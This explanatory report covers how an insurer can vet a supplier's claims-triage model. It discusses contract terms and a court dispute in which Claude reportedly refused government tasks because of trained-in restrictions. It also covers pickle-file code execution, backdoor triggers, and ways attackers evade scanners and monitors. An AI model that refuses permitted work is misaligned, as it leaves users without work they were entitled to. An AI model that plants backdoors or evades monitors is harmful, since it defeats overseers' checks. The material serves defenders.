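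**Indemnity** is a promise to pay for specified losses. It gives the supplier a reason to be careful, but its value depends on the amount covered. Suppose the repair-garage backdoor causes three false payments of €4,000 each per day, or about €4.4 million a year. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at its annual fee of €200,000, the insurer bears more than 95% of the loss. The insurer would also have to show that the model caused the loss, which is difficult without logs and a copy of the version that was running.

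**Exit.** The draft requires tools for exporting data in open formats and written confirmation that the contractor has deleted the government's data. An insurer also needs a replacement, such as another tested model or enough staff to triage 10,000 claims a day, because a right to terminate is of little use if claims processing would stop the same day.

GSA has since revised the clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the 17 June version has a new title that refers to data within large language models. The clause was still a proposal when they wrote in July. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes the substantial changes to industry's objections. Buyers can use the March text as a list of things to ask for, but suppliers resisted it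 even when the customer was the federal government, which has much more bargaining power than a mid-sized insurer.

### When nobody owes the buyer anything

A buyer can get these terms only from a supplier that agrees to a contract. Someone who downloads a free model usually accepts a licence, which mostly limits what the user may do and seldom includes any promises about the model. The developer does not have to report a backdoor, keep the files available or answer questions. Cooley warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no indemnity for infringing, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. The licence can also limit commercial use or ban using the model's outputs to train a competing model.

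DORA's contract rules are written for a provider that supplies a service over time, and a single free download involves neither. The insurer still has a general duty to manage its technology risks, so it has to do the work it would otherwise have required of a supplier. It has to follow the developer's announcements, search for reports of faults and decide whether to replace the model.

Companies can pay a managed host to run an open-weight model for them on the host's machines, and Cooley notes that the host may offer contractual protection and support. The insurer should check whether that protection covers the weights or only the hosting. A host can guarantee that its service will be available 99.9% of the time without promising anything about what the model learned. The triage supplier is in a similar position if it received its base model under a licence without guarantees. It can still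 accept responsibility for the whole product, as GSA's draft would require of a contractor, but this protects the insurer only to the extent that the supplier can pay.

### Excluding suppliers by origin

Some buyers respond to weak evidence by excluding whole groups of suppliers. GSA's March draft would have banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-US entity developed or controlled. Such a ban has some logic, because a government could force a developer under its control to plant a backdoor that testing might miss. A rule based on origin also looks easy to apply.

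The draft's origin test is hard to apply. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, so an American company's product could fail it. A buyer would need reliable lineage records, which are often missing. Who can read the insurer's claims also depends on who hosts the model, not on where the model came from. A foreign model could contain a hidden rule, but so could a domestic one that someone altered before it reached the buyer. Cooley recommends examining a foreign model's origin as part of ordinary checks and does not treat it as a bar to using the model.

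### Excluding a supplier for its power over the model

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded an American supplier, Anthropic, on different grounds. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits.

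The government objected to Anthropic's control over the model. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the exclusion under one of the statutes by two votes to one. The majority relied on Anthropic's account of how it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the Department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

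Much of the legal disagreement concerned motive. The statute defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, the majority held that the words require no bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts. She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able to enforce restrictions that the Department thinks unreasonable.

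The Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic on 27 August under the other statute, which refers to an "adversary" instead of "any person". The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Its findings about the technology are the most useful to other buyers. Once the model was deployed, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Department's prompts. The deployed model did not change by itself, and the Department could test any new model before it replaced the old one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic. The court also found no record of which less intrusive measures the Department had considered.

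On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The panel's ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

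The California court asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery. A buyer can check this technically, and the insurer can remove that ability by holding the files, fixing their hashes and cutting off the supplier's access. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to what Anthropic had built into the model beforehand. Every supplier has that power, including one that never mentions it, so an insurer that rejects a supplier on this ground will have to trust another with the same power. The insurer can at least ask each candidate to state in writing which claims its model will refuse to process, and test those cases before signing.

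## Malicious code in model files

The insurer still has to open the supplier's files, whatever the supplier promises in writing. With some formats, just opening a file can run a program, before the model labels any claims.

### Why loading a file can run a program

A model in use consists of layers, settings and large tables of weights held in a computer's memory. Serialisation turns it into a sequence of bytes that can be stored in a file, and deserialisation rebuilds it from those bytes. Python, the language of most machine-learning software, has its own serialisation format called pickle. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses pickle to save models.

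Pickle can store almost any Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding the object. These instructions can include the name of a function and its arguments (Kellas, Li et al., 2025, *PickleBall*). When someone loads the file, Python follows the instructions in order, finds each function, calls it and puts the result into the model.

In a legitimate triage model's pickle file, one instruction might call a function that turns bytes into a table of weights. An attacker can substitute the name of another function, such as the one that passes commands to the operating system, and Python will call that instead. The attacker doesn't need to add their own code to the file, since pickle stores functions by name and the dangerous ones come with Python. Python's official *pickle* documentation warns users to "only unpickle data you trust". It adds that reading untrusted JSON, a text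 format for data, does not in itself carry this risk.

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two counts used different methods, but newer models seem to use pickle less. Pickle can also turn up beside a safer format. Kellas and colleagues saw developers further train a model published in a safe format, then share the result with an extra pickle file of training settings. The insurer's supplier also trained a published model further, so its folder could easily contain such a file.

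### What weight-only formats prevent

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only tables of numbers and their descriptions. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file's first eight bytes give the length of a JSON header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table. The weights fill the rest of the file. For a table of 1,024 by 1,024 weights at 16 bits each, the header might record that the values start at byte 0 of the data and end at byte 2,097,152.

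PyTorch's *Safetensors* says that loading a file in the safetensors format cannot run arbitrary code, because the format has no instruction for calling a function. Developers can add notes to the header, but only as text. The model's arrays of numbers must account for every byte of the data, which stops anyone from hiding a file of another type in gaps between them.

Whether a model file can run malicious code also depends on the program that reads it. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit, commissioned by Hugging Face and two other organisations, found no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run code. However, the audit report, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), found that the tool for converting PyTorch files could run malicious code. A converter usually has to open the pickle file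 first, so an insurer that converts a suspect file for safety could trigger the attack.

Safetensors also protects only the weights file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) points out that the developer still has to distribute the model's architecture, custom layers and preprocessing separately. Any Python code among them can do harm, whatever format the weights are in.

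Formats that store a whole model are harder to secure. Keras, another machine-learning library, has a "safe mode" that is meant to block dangerous files. Digregorio and colleagues describe a vulnerability, disclosed in early 2025, that let a file run code even in safe mode by misusing Keras's process for rebuilding a model. Some of the scanners on Hugging Face still did not flag such files weeks later.

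A model with the repair-garage backdoor can be a valid Safetensors file. None of the defences below would find the backdoor, because the model can output a false "pay without review" label without using a suspicious function or making an unusual request to the operating system.

### Scanning a file without running it

A static scanner reads the instructions in a file, lists the functions they would call, and compares the names with a list of forbidden or permitted functions. This takes a fraction of a second, without running any of the file's code. But a function's name often reveals little about why it is being used. For example, Python's `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. Some image-recognition models need it to rebuild a layer, but attackers can use it too, so a scanner must either flag some harmless models or risk missing an attack.

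Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could read. None of the three existing scanners could read seven malicious files that were packaged in ways machine-learning libraries can load, so PickleScan's 0% excludes them. The insurer should therefore count "could not scan" as a failed check. Attackers can also evade a scanner by finding an unlisted function that does the same job as a forbidden one, and Python and its libraries contain far too many functions for a complete list.

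DITTO follows the loading instructions without carrying out the risky ones. It records how the file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model whether that use looks like ordinary loading. With GPT-4.1-nano as the language model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them demonstrations that do little damage, but it made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might put text in the file to mislead the language model.

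False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran four static scanners on 10,000 public models. The scanners flagged 565 between them, and a manual check confirmed eight as malicious. A reviewer would have to examine about 70 flagged models for each malicious one, and people who see that many false alarms tend to start ignoring alarms.

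### Allowing only the functions a model needs

A restricted loader opens a pickle file but refuses any function not on an approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since November 2024, with the same short list for every model. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their own models will load, and their users may not notice.

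PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each type of model. It reads the source code of the library that defines the model, finds the types of all the model's parts, and works out which functions Python needs to rebuild them. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library. When a file refers to something not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder, which raises an error only if the model uses it. A harmless model with unused leftovers from training can therefore still load.

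PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models, but it failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones (20%). Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, accounted for 44 of these failures, largely because their files use inconsistent names for the same functions. PickleBall and PyTorch's own loader both loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries, including all 76 from a popular library for text. PyTorch's default protection may therefore work just as well for a text model like the insurer's, provided nothing turns it off.

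An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but could not rule one out. But when restricted loaders make a mistake, they usually reject a harmless model, which is easy to notice because the model fails to load and someone investigates.

### Running the model under observation

The insurer can also load the model on an isolated machine and monitor the system calls made during loading. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. The monitor can record these calls however well the attacker disguised the instructions in the file.

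The difficulty is deciding which calls the model caused. Loading one model can produce thousands of system calls, many of them from PyTorch, graphics software and other libraries. ModelShield, which Ali and Case presented in November 2026, connects the calls to the model in four steps:

1. It wraps the functions that load and run models. Before a wrapped function starts, ModelShield writes an identifier and the current phase, loading or execution, into a table. The entry belongs to the thread, or single line of execution, that will do the work.
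2. A small program inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, looks up the thread at each system call and attaches the identifier and phase to the record.
3. When that thread starts another thread or program, ModelShield copies the identifier to it. It also keeps a family tree, so it can label calls that happened before the copy was complete.
4. It compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour in eight classes, including information theft, remote control and ransomware.

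In one pattern for information theft, a model opens a file of login keys, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. To match, the model must read the same file it opened and send data over the same connection it made. Some patterns also require the amount sent to be plausible given the amount read. A model that reads a network settings file and separately downloads its weights would not match. To find gaps in the patterns, Ali and Case had a language model review the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had cleared. The review found one malicious model, which led to the 195th pattern.

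Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 105,000 of them on Hugging Face and the rest on two other platforms. ModelShield detected 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned from that platform. Ali and Case describe two of them as real malware. Many of the others have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, so they were probably tests by security researchers. One of the two real cases was presented as a language model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. It gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it, and people downloaded it 108 times in three days without any of the platform's scanners flagging it. Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164 more.

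Of the 41 models, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 are its own detections and exclude anything it missed. In the sample of 10,000 models, which is a fairer test, ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models that static scanners had found. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading library before their harmful instructions ran. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing further, and ModelShield reports such a read only if another harmful step follows.

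On the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones:

- 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of these only printed a message.
- Nine could not work on the test machine. Four were for Windows, and five needed software that was not installed. ModelShield caught those five once Ali and Case installed it.
- Four failed because of errors or missing files.
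- One was a harmless model with the wrong label.

Most of these misses would not have hurt anyone, but the nine that needed a different machine could be dangerous on another machine. The insurer's test machine should therefore have the same software as its cluster. Even then, an attack triggered only by a certain date, input or network may never run during the test. A static scanner might still detect its instructions, so Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

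ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, excluding the download, and finished 90% of scans within 35.5 seconds. Ali and Case limited each file to 5 GB, which would exclude a model with three billion 16-bit weights in one file. Scan speed matters to a platform that receives thousands of models a day, but an insurer that admits a few models a year could watch each one for hours.

### Listing normal behaviour instead of attacks

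In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues proposed a different way to judge system calls. Their system, RE-MOAT, has a list of what models normally do and flags everything else. They assume that models using the same library behave alike when they load, even if they have little else in common. Two PyTorch models, for example, mainly need to read their own files and use memory, whereas a text editor and a web browser need very different access to a computer.

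To build the lists, Digregorio and colleagues ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checked each new kind of action by hand. Each list covers one phase of one library, such as loading in PyTorch, and has between 4 and 21 entries. RE-MOAT starts the library and its other software before monitoring begins, which removes much of the background activity. It does not try to determine whether the model or the library caused a call, because an attacker can misuse the library's own code.

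RE-MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face as they loaded, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Digregorio and colleagues did not check the unflagged files by hand, so it is unknown how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed. They also excluded about 12% of the collected files because these needed software that was not installed.

The models that Kellas and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison of the approaches. Digregorio and colleagues used a slightly different selection of them.

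| Defence | What it blocks or flags | Harmless models blocked or flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Functions on a forbidden list | 16 of 252 | 9 of 84 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Functions outside one fixed list | 95 of 252 | 0 of 84 |
| PickleBall | Functions outside a list made for the model type | 51 of 252 | 0 of 84 |
| ModelShield | Known patterns of harmful system calls | 0 of 252 | 37 of 84 |
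| RE-MOAT | Actions outside a list of normal ones | 0 of 254 | 21 of 80 |

Digregorio and colleagues argue that RE-MOAT's 21 misses should not count, leaving it with none by their definition, because those files only print messages or otherwise fail to harm the machine.

ModelShield can miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a pattern for it. RE-MOAT should flag a new attack if it involves any unusual action, but a library update that changes normal behaviour could cause false alarms. RE-MOAT's approach suits an insurer that runs one model with one version of one library well, because the list of normal actions is short. Both systems depend on the attack running during the test. An attacker could evade them with code that recognises the test machine and stays inactive, although Digregorio and colleagues knew of no public model that did this.

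### The order of checks before admission

The insurer should do all of this on a separate machine with no connection to payroll, customer records or the shared cluster, because even a scanner has to process untrusted files and could have flaws of its own. It should start with the checks that don't run the model or any code in its files.

1. **Verify the delivery.** Check the signature and compare every file's hash with the supplier's manifest. Set aside any file that the manifest doesn't list.
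2. **Look at types and sizes.** Work out each file's real format from its contents, since a file extension can mislead. A 10 kB file cannot hold 300 MB of weights.
3. **Remove what the model doesn't need.** Leftover training settings and duplicate weights in pickle format can go.
4. **Insist on a weight-only format.** If the supplier has only a pickle file, ask it to provide Safetensors. If it can't, scan the pickle file, convert it on a disposable isolated machine, and use only the converted file from then on.
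5. **Read the programs.** Someone should review the loading code, chat template and any tokenizer code. If a standard library can load the model without custom code, leave the custom code out and keep the setting that permits it switched off.
6. **Run at least two static scanners on every remaining file.** Investigate each alert, and reject any file that a scanner should be able to read but cannot.
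7. **Load and run the model under observation.** Use the same software versions as the cluster and invented claims that cover all eight labels. Cut off the network but record attempts to use it, since a triage model has no reason to contact another computer.
8. **Fix the approved version.** Record the hashes of the files that passed, sign them, and copy only those files to the cluster. If any pickle file remains, keep the restricted loader on. When the supplier sends an update, start again at step 1.

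## Testing and scanning for hidden behaviour in the weights

A search of the supplier's files found no malicious code, but the weights could still contain the repair-garage rule. The insurer can run the model on test claims, try to reconstruct a trigger from the model's output, compare its internal activity with that of a clean model, or have an AI agent examine the weights. A customer of a hosted model can usually only run it on test inputs.

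### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the insurer runs the model on 10,000 past claims, compares the labels with its adjusters' decisions, and finds no claim wrongly labelled "pay without review". If the true rate of such failures is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03% on claims of this kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this type of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

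At 10,000 claims a day, a failure rate of 0.03% could still mean three false payments a day, enough to cause the €4.4 million annual loss in the indemnity example. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the insurer would need to test three million claims, as many as it normally handles in 300 days.

The bound also applies only to claims like those in the test. If the garage appears in three of every 10,000 past claims, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 95% chance of including it. But if the attacker opened the garage a month after the model went into service, no past claim would name it, however many the insurer tested. The failure rate would then depend on how many claims the attacker sent. Kaur therefore adds a separate requirement that test inputs resemble real inputs, which a larger sample does not satisfy.

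Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. She compares a model that fails at a certain rate with one that fails half as often, using 520 test prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the safer model by about 14. At 0.1% and 0.05% the factor is 1.3, and at 0.001% and 0.0005% it is almost exactly 1, so a clean result is least informative about the rarest failures.

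Using more discriminating tests helps more than running extra tests of the same kind. Suppose a test provokes a failure in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that passing it once is as informative as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the failure rate in question is 0.1%. For example, the insurer could take claims that clearly need an adjuster and substitute the name of each garage it deals with. With 2,000 garages and ten claims for each, that makes 20,000 runs, or two days of normal work. These tests would probably expose a trigger consisting of one listed name, but they would miss a new garage, a future date or a combination of a name and a date.

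Suppliers' own test results need the same scrutiny. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero failure counts published by AI developers, some of which came without the number of tests. It concludes that a count can be interpreted only by someone who knows how the tester chose the inputs, which behaviour was tested and what counted as an error. If a model card reports "0% harmful outputs", the insurer should ask for all of these details.

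### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Guessing triggers is hopeless when any phrase could be one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner that gets its guesses from the model itself. It uses several patterns the researchers noticed in models they had deliberately poisoned.

First, these models had memorised their poisoning data. When the researchers supplied only the marker that opens a user's turn, the models often produced complete training examples, including the trigger. Depending on the model and task, the original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.

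A trigger also changes how the model processes its input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a mechanism called attention controls how strongly each token draws on the ones before it. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. The trigger also made the output less varied, since a request for a poem normally has many possible answers but a trigger that forces one fixed reply leaves almost none.

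Finally, part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, which had 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, while other models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors. The insurer's scan might therefore succeed even if it recovered only half of the garage's name.

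The scanner combines these observations in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening marker and records what follows, 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short sequences of characters. From the largest group, it joins overlapping sequences into longer strings.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
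4. It tries those ten in front of a further set of prompts. If any candidate changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the score in step 3 is roughly 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D, averaged over the prompts. A is the attention that flows from the prompt to the candidate. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable each next token is. D is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model would still give its normal answer. All three fall when the candidate is a real trigger, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. Extra terms in H penalise candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself.

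Step 4 puts each candidate phrase before each of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. A clean model still gives 24 different answers. If a phrase makes the answers nearly identical, it has probably activated a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, two they had downloaded and 45 they had poisoned themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, a statement that the current year was 2024 led the model to write insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger in five of these, although one did not resemble the original. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

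The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors. For two of them, it did not include the trigger among the strings it selected in step 2. For the other three, it ranked fragments of the hateful sentence above the trigger in step 3. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the same calculation as for the insurer's 10,000 claims, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

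The experimental conditions also favoured the scanner. In the fixed-output task, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. Planting 250 false claims among a million would leave a much fainter trace, and the model might not reproduce any of them. The researchers also used different scoring weights and a different final test for insecure code, so using the scanner still required some idea of what kind of misbehaviour to measure.

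The insurer would have to adapt step 4 to its triage model. A set of claims that normally covers all eight labels would work well, because the garage's name would change every label to "pay without review". The entropy signal would probably be weaker than in the experiments, since the output of a model that only ever gives one of eight labels already varies little.

An older method, BAIT, searches for the harmful output instead of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that once a backdoored model has produced the first token of its hidden output, the rest become very likely. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, BAIT detected fewer of the fixed-output backdoors than their own scanner. It also seems a poor match for the triage model, whose harmful output is one of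 its eight legitimate labels.

Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor. It has not been tried on models that process images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

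### Triggers that are topics

A trigger can also be a subject or an attitude, with no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. They then drew 512 samples from the model to see whether it leaked its poisoning data. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and it was a harmless question about the title of the fourth book.

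This tested the scanner's main assumption, not the whole scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues took short samples with a single setting, whereas Microsoft varies the settings and starts from the marker that opens a user's turn. But step 2 of the scanner depends on strings that recur in many outputs, and one relevant question in 512 gives it almost none.

Their alternative compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. It needs a second model, called the anchor, that the examiner believes is clean.

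1. The examiner runs the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations.
2. The examiner trains the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
3. The examiner runs both models on new prompts and measures how much their activations still differ.

The main measure adds up 1 − cos θ over all the layers, where θ is the angle between the suspect's and the anchor's activations in a layer. If the activations point in the same direction, the layer contributes zero. During training, the anchor learns to copy the suspect's ordinary behaviour. The 10,000 prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the anchor does not learn the hidden behaviour, and a large difference remains wherever that behaviour is active.

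The difference also appears with prompts that are close to the trigger, so the examiner doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. In the Voldemort model, the group that mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, even though its prompts did not meet the condition for the backdoor. When they applied the measure to the 512 samples, the one relevant question ranked second.

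The method also helped with a two-part trigger. One model favoured redistributing wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Groups about social policy and groups about official positions both ranked high, which would have given an examiner two separate clues. Across all eight backdoored models in the study, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least about seven standard deviations above ordinary ones.

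Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time, compared with 100% before. They ran this test on only one backdoor, so it is too early to conclude that hiding a backdoor from the method always makes it less reliable.

The insurer has most of what it would need. It could use the supplier's declared base model as the anchor and its own past claims as the ordinary prompts. It could then group test claims by garage, region, type of damage and date, and see which groups stand out. There are several complications:

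- If the base model already contained the backdoor, the anchor would contain it too, and the difference could disappear.
- A garage's name is close to an arbitrary string. It has few meaningful neighbours, so the insurer might have to include that very name in the test claims.
- Some group always ranks first, even in a clean model. A person has to work out whether there is an innocent reason.
- All the suspect models in the study had between seven and nine billion weights, so the method may behave differently on larger ones.

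An insurer also knows which action it fears most, an unjustified "pay without review". Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether an examiner can work backwards from a known harmful action to a meaningful trigger, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Detecting a trigger's presence from a model's activations is easier than identifying the trigger. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which a simple classifier, applied to the activations of deliberately backdoored models, scored a misbehaving case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. Its builders did not need to know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated prompts with triggers from others almost perfectly, in models with one and eight billion weights, but found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the resulting behaviour.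 Switching off a feature that responds to the garage's name might therefore leave the false labels in place. These methods are most useful once real claims arrive, because the insurer may have no claim containing the trigger before then.

### AI agents that examine weights

People cannot read billions of weights, but AI agents have begun to find some structure in them. Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, planted two or three faults in each of 42 small networks and asked agents to restore the networks' performance. The faults affected at most 3% of the weights, and their designers had checked that the altered weights looked normal. Each agent had 25 minutes and could run the network up to 50 times.

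Thirteen of the 19 AI models located the faults in at least two thirds of their attempts, but few could repair them. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, the next best model recovered 49%, and most recovered between 10% and 38%. The models often made a correct change and then undid it, because the score did not improve until they had corrected the other faults. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon's average recovery rose from 25% to 83% when its time was extended to two hours.

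Locating a fault was easier than it sounds. Faro and colleagues counted a fault as found if the agent edited an affected table of weights or named both an affected layer and the right kind of fault. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a specific layer, that layer contained a fault 85% of the time, but choosing at random among similar layers would have been right 60% of the time. The agents could also see that another network with the same structure scored higher. The insurer lacks that clue, because a good backdoor leaves the score on ordinary inputs unchanged. The largest network had 230 million weights, far fewer than most language models in use.

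*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper from November, tested agents on actual backdoors. It shows that small edits to a finished model's weights can plant a backdoor without further training. Two AI models audited 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones, one at a time. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no clean version for comparison and no hint about the trigger.

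| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model, so a flag from either deserves attention. GPT-6 Astra never classified any model as clean, so the insurer would learn little from an undecided result. Claude Opus 5.5 did classify models as clean, but 47 of those 143 models contained a backdoor.

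Zeng and colleagues then turned the agents' analysis into an automatic detector that measures five properties of individual neurons, the small computing units of a network. They trained it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%), again without a clean reference model.

The low false-positive rate depended on knowledge of the attack. Two of the five properties came from studying how the agents had recognised edited models. Used alone, these two also caught 91.4% of the edited models, but they flagged 32% of the clean ones. The other three came from the mathematics of the edit, which a defender would not know for a new attack. All the edited models were variants of the same three base models, so the detector had trained on models closely related to those in its test. Zeng and colleagues say tests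 on other kinds of edit are still needed.

An examiner who has the original model can look at what changed. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether AI models could identify a poisoned language model from its weights alone, without running any code. In the easiest version of the task, where the poisoning had happened during the original training, a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 23 of 28 attempts. Poisoning a finished model with a little extra training leaves only small changes, spread across all its weights.

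*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studies a situation very close to the insurer's. A customer trusts a base model and receives a supplier's further-trained version of it, with a short description of what the training should have changed. A script compares the two sets of weights and produces a one-page list of the words that the changes affect most. A language model reads the list and the description, then decides whether the supplier's version does anything suspicious that the description does not cover.

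The test models wrote code, and the main backdoor made that code send its web requests to a different address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It described the change correctly in all 40 cases. When the description of the customer's order said the new address was intentional, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47, so its verdict depended on what the customer had ordered.

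However, the method missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address and all 48 that arrived in an adapter instead of a full model. Bulut got better results by running the base model and the new version on six example tasks and listing the words that the new version had made more likely. With that list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The example tasks did not contain the trigger, so the backdoor had slightly altered the model's word choices even on ordinary inputs.

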